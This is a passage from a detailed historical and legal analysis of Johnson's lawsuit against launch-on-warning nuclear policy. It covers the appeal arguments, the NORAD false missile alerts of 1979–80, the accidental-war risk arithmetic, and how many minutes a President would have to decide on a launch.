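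The argument also fits launch on warning unusually badly. As Brisson had tried to argue, Congress can pay for equipment without approving the procedures for using it. The orders themselves cost almost nothing, so a member of Congress who opposed the policy might have found no budget item to vote against. Penrose would say only that Congress was funding the capability "if in fact" the military was acquiring it, and approval means less when the government will not say what Congress has approved.

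### A threat that deters a strike on Washington

Penrose's most persuasive argument was about deterring a "decapitation" attack, in which a submarine's missile destroys Washington. A Soviet leader who believed such an attack would prevent any American response might be tempted to launch one. According to Penrose, Johnson wanted the Constitution to bar Congress and the President from building even a capability that might deter such a leader.

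One judge found this convincing. He said that having the technology to respond would be "a powerful deterrent from shooting in the first place". Penrose agreed, and compared launch on warning with the American refusal to promise never to strike first, which Judge Ferguson had raised with Brisson. Officials defended that refusal partly because it left hostile powers uncertain about what the United States would do. Similarly, even if no President would ever launch on a warning, a Soviet planner who could not be sure of that would have to allow for the possibility. A judgment declaring launch on warning unconstitutional would remove some of that uncertainty, and the United States would lose the deterrent effect even if its orders stayed the same.

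The example also helps Johnson. If a missile could arrive in 90 seconds, as Penrose had said, there would be no time to consult the President. A launch before the warhead landed would therefore need either a machine that could order it or a commander authorized in advance. A shorter flight time strengthens the argument for a prompt response, but it also makes it harder to claim that the President would decide.

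Deterring a strike on Washington also does not require launch on warning. Destroying the capital would leave most American missiles intact, and a commander elsewhere with authority to retaliate could do so after the explosion. Giving a commander that authority raises constitutional problems of its own, but the retaliation would not depend on electronic sensors being right. Launch on warning does more to protect missiles in their silos, a purpose Penrose hardly mentioned.

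### No standard to apply

The judge who praised the technology's deterrent effect had first said that the subject might be beyond his capability, "which really raises the political question issue". This was probably the most helpful remark for the government that morning, because the judge was admitting that he did not know how to assess the policy.

A court hearing the case on its merits would have had to decide how many minutes a President needs for competent judgment, how much evidence conclusively confirms an attack, and how great a probability of accident amounts to surrendering a constitutional power. Law books contain no answers to these questions. An engineer might estimate the probability, but a judge would still need a legal reason for accepting one number and rejecting another.

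The remark that all machines, including automobiles, are fallible helps the government's case. If every machine fails sometimes, the complaint is about how much failure to tolerate in return for deterrence, and officials make that kind of choice more often than courts do. Penrose responded to the remark by turning to the lack of a workable standard, and a judge told him that his time was up.

He could draw on a recent case, *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984). Women living near Greenham Common had sued in New York, together with two members of Congress, Ronald Dellums and Ted Weiss, to stop the deployment of 96 cruise missiles at the Common. They argued that the missiles created a substantial risk of nuclear war or of a nuclear accident. Judge Edelstein dismissed the case because he could find no workable standard for judging a decision to deploy missiles. The Second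 Circuit (1985), which ruled on the appeal some months before Johnson's hearing, did not suggest that his analysis was wrong.

The Greenham plaintiffs were asking a judge to find a particular weapon too dangerous, whereas Johnson's Article I objection, at least, raised the more familiar legal question of whether the President had made a decision that belonged to Congress. The government's argument about standards is therefore strongest against the claims that depend on probability and response time. It is weaker against a claim that the President has handed over his command altogether, because a court could decide that without measuring how often the computers fail.

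### What Penrose conceded

A judge asked whether the government was claiming that Article III of the Constitution, which sets out the power of the federal courts, gave them no authority to decide if a President had unconstitutionally declared war. Penrose said it was not. He agreed that a court could decide whether a President was waging war without a declaration, and that this power went back to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established judicial review.

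This damaged his textual argument, because if the Constitution gave every question about war to the other branches, a court could not decide any of them. The judge therefore concluded that Penrose must be asking for "some prudential limitation", meaning that the court had the power to rule but would be wise not to use it in this case. That left the decision partly to the judges' discretion.

Penrose tried to limit the concession to cases in which the President was fighting a protracted war, beyond the limits of the War Powers Resolution, while Congress resisted and refused to declare war. Even then, he said only that he could not rule out a court having jurisdiction. His conditions would fit another Vietnam, but a nuclear war would not be protracted, and Congress would probably not debate it while it was going on. A court would have to consider the launch procedures beforehand or not at all.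 Penrose did not say how his concession could apply to nuclear weapons.

### The facts the government did not have to dispute

The district court granted the government's motion to dismiss before the government had answered Johnson's complaint. A defendant in a federal case can move for dismissal at the start, arguing in effect that the plaintiff should lose even if everything he alleges is true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true only to decide the motion, so the defendant has not admitted them and can still deny them in his answer if the motion fails.

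Brisson told the judges that Johnson's facts stood "uncontradicted and undenied". This was correct but helped him less than it seemed to, because the rule that judges accept such facts does not extend to legal conclusions. A judge could accept the Hart-Goldwater count of missile display conferences without accepting that Congress had lost its power to declare war. The alleged "substantial probability" of accidental war is harder to classify, since a probability is a fact but calling it substantial is a judgment. Many lower courts also treat the political-question doctrine as a limit on their own jurisdiction, and a judge deciding whether he has jurisdiction can sometimes look at evidence outside the complaint.

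The judges did not show much interest in the rule. One of them said he tended to accept one part of the lawsuit "at face value", but it is unclear from the transcript which part. He had just said that missiles might leave no time for human judgment and that "we are not perfect". The sentence in the transcript saying that machines can make mistakes is one of Johnson's bracketed additions.

The government usually sought dismissal by arguing that the case raised a political question. In *Atlee v. Laird*, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, it offered four grounds for dismissal but relied mainly on the political-question argument at the hearing, and the judges considered only that argument. In *Mottola v. Nixon*, Trask recorded, it also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the government was immune from suit. At Johnson's hearing, Penrose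 spoke only about the political question, although Brisson had named standing as one of the two issues in the appeal.

This approach had an obvious advantage for the Pentagon. If the case had gone ahead, Johnson could have asked for documents and testimony about the warning system, and the government would have had to produce them or claim secrecy. It would also have had to respond to each allegation in the complaint, including that its launch procedures left the President no time for competent judgment. Because the courts dismissed the suit first, Weinberger never had to admit or deny that claim.

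## How often the warning system gave false alerts

Because the case was dismissed early, no court heard evidence on how reliable the warning system was. Most of the public evidence came from Congress. After two alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Gary Hart of Colorado and Barry Goldwater of Arizona, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted the alarms of the previous eighteen months and explained the most serious ones. Johnson attached the report to his complaint, but the number he took from it was not his best evidence.

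### What the 3,703 conferences were

The senators counted the command posts' conference calls at each of the three levels. Only the highest level would have brought in the President. A missile display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought there might be, a threat assessment conference followed, in which officers also ordered the first steps to protect their forces.

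| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences took place over 547 days, or about 6.8 a day. The rate rose from 4.2 a day in 1979 to 11.9 a day in the first half of 1980, and the senators did not say why. Their counts stop at 30 June 1980.

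Brisson told the appeal judges that American sensors received "thousands of false alerts" each year, and she read out the senators' sentence about the 3,703 conferences. But the senators used "routine" for conferences about events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches, so most of these calls were not about a warning of attack. The figure of 147 calls, or about two a week, was closer to what Johnson needed, though some of those may have concerned real Soviet test launches.

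According to the sentence Brisson read, each of the 3,703 conferences resulted from either a sensor detecting a real physical event or a change in how the sensors were set up. The satellites compare the heat they detect with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches, and other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can produce similar patterns. In 1975, according to Schaefer, a gas pipeline fire in Siberia dazzled an early-warning satellite, and the US military at first assumed that a secret Soviet weapon had done it. Operators could make the satellites less sensitive, but would then risk missing a real launch.

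The senators mentioned computer error only in the next sentence. A computer or piece of communications equipment could transmit false information without any outside event prompting it. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The passage supports Johnson's claim that electronic warnings were often wrong, but not his claim that computers were the reason. His definition of launch-on-warning capability covers any "electronically generated warning", including one triggered by a pipeline fire, but his allegation of a substantial probability of war referred to computer-related error. He could have replied that computers help decide whether a heat pattern looks like a missile, but the senators did not classify it that way.

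The four threat assessment conferences are better evidence for Johnson, because computers or their operators caused two of them. The other two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

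On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The system calculates a "fan" of places where a missile might land. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The launch was real, and only the estimate of that missile's target was alarming.

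### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. NORAD was testing software on the computers that processed live warnings, and a simulated attack from the test passed into the live system. The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre saw it on their screens at the same time.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the story. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), this was a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the live displays. NORAD spent four months investigating. In March its commander, General Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force Chief of Staff that his investigators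 could not reproduce the failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, but he promised that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

This alert went further than the others. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post, an aircraft from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. Schaefer adds that the Air Force put every intercontinental missile base on low-level alert, and that air traffic control centres received notice to prepare to clear the skies.

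Accounts differ on how quickly the officers realised their mistake. Schaefer wrote that they found the error within six minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no attack, and that some people had doubted the warning from the start. NORAD's briefers told Hart that their officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. But according to the heading of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens that an "attack was underway". The briefers were explaining an embarrassment to a senator, so the Archive's account deserves some weight. If it is right, the people who were supposed to catch the error believed for a while that the attack was real.

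Hart also asked why NORAD had allowed testing on the live computers. The briefers replied that NORAD had asked for a separate machine but had not received the money. After the alert, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter five days after the alert that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

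### A faulty chip and a badly designed message

The alerts of 1980 had a simpler cause, a faulty computer chip. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip, which newspapers priced at 46 cents, was in the device that prepared the messages for transmission, and it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The other posts therefore received reports of missiles that did not exist. NORAD did not see these false reports because its own screens got their data by another route and it had no display of the messages it was sending.

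The first fault came on 28 May, when the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody reacted, and Hart and Goldwater did not mention it. It became public only when the government declassified documents decades later.

On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 within seconds. The Strategic Air Command called NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, the Strategic Air Command's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to Carter, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false display, and after twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly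 already landed.

By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, the officers at all four posts had decided that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, each post had a different number on its screen, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered a procedure under which the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive.

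NORAD then installed software to catch a repeat and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles. The new software did not stop the message, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes. Oddly, NORAD was still sending its computers' output to the Strategic Air Command while it tried to reproduce the fault.

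The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says officers handled the 6 June alert without escalating it to a threat assessment conference. The senators' total of four such conferences is therefore probably right, although auditors reviewing the system for the House of Representatives counted 6 June as a fifth.

In a famous story about these alerts, Robert Gates, then on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report the launch of 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association,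 dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, since the screens that night showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to wake Carter over an attack that officers in the command posts had already dismissed or soon would. But the story is second-hand, and Gates did not publish it until 1996.

### What the auditors blamed

Hart and Goldwater thought the government's rules for buying computers had left NORAD with outdated machines. Those rules came from the Brooks Act of 1965, named after Jack Brooks, who by 1980 chaired the House Government Operations Committee. He asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the rules had caused the false alerts.

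GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the Brooks Act was not to blame. That suited Brooks, but the auditors gave reasons. They traced the November alert to faulty procedure and the June alerts to software that did not check outgoing warnings against the data that had gone into them, so errors caused by the failed chip went undetected. The auditors considered both kinds of failure preventable. They did not consider the alert over the Kuril launch preventable, because no system could be built to cover every exception.

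GAO was more worried about the system as a whole, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions and was five years late. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed to process data as it arrived, and eight contractors had worked under four contract offices. The auditors wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

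NORAD corrected the faults that investigators had found. It changed the format of the line-check message, added software to trace each warning through the system, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending. The Strategic Air Command had ordered its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. It now told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors.

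These changes did not end the false alerts. In September 1985, between the hearing in Johnson's appeal and the ruling, the head of GAO told Congress that false events "have not stopped", although he gave no number (Bowsher 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so the posts could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences. Disagreement between the screens had helped officers see that the June 1980 warning was false, but it is a less reliable sign of a false warning if the screens can also disagree about a real attack.

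### Whether the checks worked

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because the machines had produced false information and people had recognised it. Only people could order action, and the action they ordered was limited. Starting a bomber's engines helps it avoid being destroyed on the ground but does not send it to attack. Johnson had left bombers out of his definition of launch on warning for a similar reason. An opinion article in Warrior Maven, a defence website, still uses the senators' report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and points out that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference.

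Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, advised Carter on how to answer the public's questions. He wrote that the right people had recognised the June warnings as false within two or three minutes, and that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. He had been more worried in his first memo to Carter, a few days earlier. He called the situation very serious and said the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", though he believed the safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information. He wanted to fix the system "with a minimum of publicity". The "no chance" claim was meant for the press, so it is weaker evidence than the private memo.

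The strongest evidence that the checks worked is that the sensors were separate from the computers that processed their data, so in June the officers could see that no satellite or radar had detected anything. That check took a few minutes at most, well within a long-range missile's flight time, and did not depend on anyone's courage or intuition.

But the June alerts were about the easiest kind to catch, because the fault was in the last stage, after the sensor data had been analysed, and it produced numbers that made no sense. Programmers had designed the simulated attack of November to look real, and it appeared on several posts' screens at once, so the officers had to check it against the sensors. In October and March that check could not rule out an attack, because the sensors themselves had raised the alarm. A radar that tracks a falling rocket body is working properly, so officers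 have to work out what the object is. If it were a missile from a submarine, they might have only a few minutes to do so.

All of these alerts also happened when nobody expected a war. Relations with Moscow were poor, and worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but no confrontation made an attack likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarised, argued that a false alert during a crisis, or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test, might have led officers to launch the bombers or do something worse. He also objected that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician and ignored faults in the design of the command system. His argument about a false alert at a worse moment cannot be proved, but it is plausible, because officers judge a warning partly by how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and an attack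 seems more likely in a crisis.

False alerts could also weaken the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that came just after a false one. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms might cause someone to ignore a real one. Launch on warning needed officers who would believe a warning quickly, even though safety during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had depended on officers doubting the data.

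In a White House memo in the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against launching Minuteman missiles rapidly on an electronic warning. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that the warning systems were "just not good enough". The memo would have helped Johnson's case, but it was secret.

Both sides therefore claimed more than the record supports. People caught every false alert, usually within minutes, but all of them came in peacetime. Nobody had tested whether people would catch one in a crisis, and no alert had reached the President, whose judgment would have been the last check before a launch.

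### How a small yearly chance adds up

A risk of accidental war that looks negligible in any one year can become substantial over decades, and the arithmetic is simple. Call the chance of an accidental nuclear war in one year *p*. The chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *p*. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one accidental war in that time is

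1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 30 years, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent.

The 1 per cent is an assumption. Nobody has measured *p*, and the absence of an accidental war is only weak evidence of its value. American early-warning radars were operating by 1960, when echoes from the moon caused one in Greenland to give a false alert of a missile attack. By the appeal hearing in 1985, there had been 25 years without an accidental war. The table shows how likely that would have been for different values of *p*.

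| Assumed yearly chance *p* | Chance of an accidental war in 30 years | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 79 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 26 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 3 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

No accidental war has happened so far, which is some evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent. But this record would be unsurprising at either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, unlike one of 0.01 per cent, would make accidental war a serious prospect within a lifetime.

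The senators counted four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about 2.7 a year. For *p* to reach 1 per cent at that rate, about one such conference in 270 would have to end in a mistaken launch. But the period may have been unusually bad. Schaefer wrote that before 1979 false alerts this serious came only every few years, and at one every three years, one in 33 would have to end in a mistaken launch. An investigator can count the alerts but has to guess the chance that one ends in a launch, as Brown did when he said "no chance" and Johnson did when he said "substantial probability".

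The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely. NORAD fixed each fault after it appeared, which should have lowered the risk, while new software and shorter missile flight times may have raised it. If Sagan was right about crises, most of the danger in any thirty-year period would fall within a few weeks of crisis, and an average taken from quiet years would understate the risk.

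## Whether the policy existed, and whether a computer would decide

A false alert can start a war only if somebody has arranged to launch missiles on a warning. When the appeal judges asked Brisson whether the government had done so, she said yes and then no, partly because "launch-on-warning capability" could mean several things. It could mean that the sensors, computers and missiles were fast enough for such a launch, that the military had procedures for it, or that the government had adopted it as declared policy. Johnson's complaint also came close to alleging that the launch would happen without any human decision. A country can have the equipment and procedures while refusing to declare a policy, and even a declared policy can leave every launch to the President.

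### The equipment

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought as early as 1961 that the United States could launch on warning. Senator Stennis had asked him whether fifteen minutes' notice, roughly what the new early-warning radars would give, was enough to pass on the warning, give the order and fire. In a letter that the National Security Archive has published, McNamara replied that it was enough to hold an emergency conference with the President and launch every bomber on alert and some of the missiles. He does not seem to have wanted to do so. A witness recalled him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was Secretary and Kennedy was President, even if avoiding it required 10,000 missiles.

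Satellites that entered service in the early 1970s roughly doubled the warning time, to nearly thirty minutes. A few years later the Air Force planned to fire a Minuteman from a test base in California in response to a satellite's signal. It wanted to "add credibility" to the Defense Department's statements that it had a launch-on-warning capability. The Deputy Secretary of Defense cancelled the test, perhaps because he thought it too controversial. The Department was therefore already claiming the capability years before Johnson sued over it.

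There is little doubt that the missiles could leave their silos in time, but it was much less certain that a President would know enough to launch them. The weak point was the connection between the sensors and the President. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which was reviewing the Pentagon's organisation, reported on how hard it was to get warning information to him. It thought that "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress, or that retaliation was justified, until he had confirmation of nuclear explosions, and by then it would be too late to launch on warning.

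### The procedures

Senior officers had said publicly that launch on warning was available to them. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) collected several of these statements while Johnson's second suit was in progress. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command had testified that launch on warning was "an option we have and must maintain", because an enemy could not be certain that the United States would not use it. General Herres, the commander of NORAD, confirmed this in later testimony. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and Pentagon official, told Congress that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because there was little confidence that they could absorb an attack before retaliating.

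Ellis knew the war plan, but the reason he gave for keeping the option would also have been a reason to claim it existed even if it did not. Blair was criticising the arrangement, so he had no such motive. He later told the Archive that he had practised launching on warning a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. The two men's testimony did not prove that the procedures were in place, but it would have supported a plain allegation that they were. Brisson did not mention any of it at the hearing.

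Declassified records show that a launch-under-attack option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, on 1 October 1979, more than four years before Johnson filed. At first it used only Minuteman missiles. After the Strategic Air Command persuaded Harold Brown that a larger attack was necessary, planners expanded the option during the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles.

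A 1978 Pentagon study by Brown's own analysts found that the option might strengthen deterrence but was "not a viable alternative" to modernising the missile force. Brown kept it as an interim measure. Odom, who thought the warning systems inadequate, had two further objections once the option was in the plan. The option was aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and if the President ordered a bigger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed. Odom asked Brzezinski to have Brown cancel the option, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

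The government had a little room to deny that it had a launch-on-warning policy because the option was called "launch under attack". Borning found that some writers used that term for a launch that waited for better evidence, either from a second kind of sensor or from reports of actual explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not require explosions. Their dictionary of military terms defined launch under attack as a launch after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact". According to the Archive, they defined launch on warning the same way. A launch under attack as they defined it therefore fit Johnson's definition of launch on warning, unless agreement between satellites and radars counts as conclusive confirmation.

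Borning expected that if the United States adopted launch on warning, it would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. He pointed out that the military would then start using a system it did not fully trust when it most needed to be cautious. Johnson's complaint would still have covered this arrangement, because Brisson had told the judges that peace lasted until the fighting began.

### What officials would say in public

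The nearest thing to a public declaration of the policy in the years around the suit came from Weinberger, the defendant. In May 1983, while defending the plan to put MX missiles in existing silos, he and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeatedly told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the missiles would be vulnerable to a Soviet first strike "only if we ride out the attack". Vessey added that the Soviets "have no assurance that we will ride out the attack". But when senators asked whether the United States was moving towards launch under attack, both men refused to say.

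This fit a long habit of keeping the question open. In 1970, during arms talks with the Soviet Union, the American negotiator Gerard Smith worried that the Soviets would think the United States had already adopted launch on warning. He quoted Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, who hoped that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. Laird expressed only a hope, but his wording would have been useful to Johnson because he treated Congress as one of the bodies that might adopt the strategy.

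At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and the leading Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow from knowing whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". Scowcroft later chaired the commission that recommended putting the MX in silos. Also in 1975, analysts at the Rand Corporation recommended developing the technical means to launch before warheads arrived but not announcing a policy of doing so, because opponents would call it dangerous.

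Presidents Carter and Reagan put much the same position into secret directives. In Presidential Directive 59 of 1980, Carter ordered planning that would give a President the option of launching vulnerable land-based missiles on warning, but he did not make launch on warning American policy. In National Security Decision Directive 13, Reagan stated that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". He also wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. Bombers were to be ready to take off on warning because a commander could recall them. Johnson had unknowingly made the same distinction when he limited his complaint to "non-recoverable" missiles.

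The government never declared a policy of launching on warning, because officials deliberately kept the public record ambiguous to deter the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times reported that Johnson lost his appeal in 1985 because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy. That was true of the public record, but any plaintiff who had to show an official policy was going to fail while the ambiguity lasted, however detailed the procedures were.

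The directives do not wholly support Johnson either. If the documents had been public in 1985, Penrose could have quoted Reagan's words about not relying on launch on warning, but he would then have had to explain why the war plan contained the option.

### The position since the Cold War

Officials have continued to say that the United States does not rely on launch on warning, though the country has kept the ability to do it. Robert Bell, a defence specialist on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, said that the country had no such strategy and never had. An opinion article in Warrior Maven cites his denial as evidence that the fear is unfounded. Bell's statement is defensible if "strategy" means a plan that the country depends on, but misleading if it suggests that the option was never in the war plan.

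According to the same article, the United States would consider launching under attack only in the least likely case, a massive missile attack on the country and its land-based missiles. But in November 1979, warning screens falsely showed that kind of attack. Limiting the option to huge attacks protects against a single stray signal, which officers would probably dismiss anyway, but not against a false picture of a huge attack.

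George W. Bush said as a presidential candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks", and President Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in American planning. Neither changed the Minuteman force's readiness to launch quickly. More than forty years after Brown's interim measure, the Pentagon stated in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it could launch nuclear forces during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike and respond afterwards.

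Blair, a critic of the arrangement, did not think that "not relying" on it was enough. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argued that the government should remove both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons from the President's options. He also wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that a President could safely wait. His proposal accepts that the President would decide, but limits the available choices.

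### How many minutes a President would have

Land-based missiles would take about thirty minutes to reach their targets. Borning wrote that satellites detected a burning missile engine within seconds and that the processed data were available within minutes. The ballistic missile radars picked up the missiles about fifteen minutes into the flight. Rand calculated in 1975 that Minutemen would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided to launch. He therefore had to decide by about the twenty-third minute of the missiles' flight.

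The lengths of the steps in between are less certain. In the table, the satellite data take three minutes to reach the command posts, and officers then take either three or six minutes to agree on what they are seeing. In Borning's account, officers discussed the false warning of 3 June 1980 for about three minutes, and the false alert of November 1979 lasted six. Reaching the President and explaining his options takes another three minutes. The figures for the satellite data and the briefing are guesses, and three minutes for the briefing is probably optimistic if the President is asleep.

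The last column covers a submarine-launched missile that hits Washington after ten minutes. The order has to leave before the capital is destroyed, and the table allows one minute for sending it.

| Minutes after the Soviet launch | Land-based missiles, quick assessment | Land-based missiles, slow assessment | Submarine missile, ten-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite data reach the command posts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
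| Officers agree that an attack is under way | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| The President has heard his options | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Latest time for his order | 23 | 23 | 9 |
| **Minutes left to choose** | **14** | **11** | **0** |

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, from the early satellite period, estimated that crews would need eleven minutes to receive, check and carry out an order, and that sending and decoding it would take four more. The President would then have had to decide by the fifteenth minute, which leaves six minutes in the quick case and three in the slow case. Blair thought this estimate was out of date and that crews needed three minutes at most. On his figure, the President could wait until about the twenty-seventh minute, though the last missiles would barely clear their silos before the warheads landed.

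Around 1970 a naval officer gave a more generous official estimate, telling a committee of arms control advisers that there were "about 20 minutes in there" when the President might decide. Thirty minutes less three for detection and seven for the launch is twenty, so his figure seems to leave no time for anybody to assess the warning.

The President has even less time if he waits for the radars. According to Borning, the American rule in the 1980s was that two physically different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. Since the radars detect missiles at about the fifteenth minute, a President who follows that rule has at most eight minutes left after the confirmation. The Soviets might also have tried to shorten the time by exploding warheads from submarines above the silos to keep the Minutemen from launching. Planners at the Strategic Air Command considered this threat in 1968 and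 thought that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to it, but also "politically unacceptable". The Archive's editors suggest that it was unacceptable because it would have reduced the President's control.

A President therefore had roughly three to fourteen minutes to respond to an attack from Soviet silos, and probably under ten if he waited for the radars. For an attack from a submarine close to the coast, he may have had none. A 1981 Pentagon report examined a case in which submarine missiles would begin hitting the command and communications systems 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time. Even with American forces on high alert, the report rated the chance of a successful launch under attack as "extremely low".

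The report partly vindicates Penrose, whose figure of three minutes for a submarine's missile was close to the Pentagon's secret one. But it undermines his best argument, about deterring a "decapitation" attack, because four years before the hearing the Pentagon had found that launching on warning would almost certainly not work against one. The Reagan administration spent heavily on command and communications partly to solve this problem, so the chances may have been better by 1985. A Soviet planner might also have been deterred if he wrongly believed that launching on warning would work.

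### Whether a quick yes is a decision

Johnson alleged that the response time left no room for "competent judgment" and concluded that the capability was "essentially autonomous". That conclusion does not follow. An autonomous machine acts unless somebody stops it, but the American procedures required an order to launch. If the President refused, or nobody could reach him, the missiles stayed in their silos unless someone else with authority gave the order.

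The evidence that a person, not a computer, would decide to launch is fairly strong. The Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as a launch by the National Command Authorities, meaning the President and the Secretary of Defense or their successors. When the head of the arms control agency complained in 1975 that launch on warning was accident-prone, Kissinger replied that the command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. None of the documents described in the Archive's collection provides for a launch by machine. Even a critic, Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament institute, told Schaefer in 1981 that she did not expect a fully automated system ever to come into use and instead expected the existing procedures to become smoother and faster.

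The President could also wait. Most of the land-based missiles might be lost, but the submarines at sea and any bombers that had taken off in time would survive, so he could still retaliate after he knew for certain that the attack was real. Penrose never made this point, although it answers the charge of autonomy better than anything he did say. It would also weaken the government's position, because the option is less necessary the easier it is to wait.

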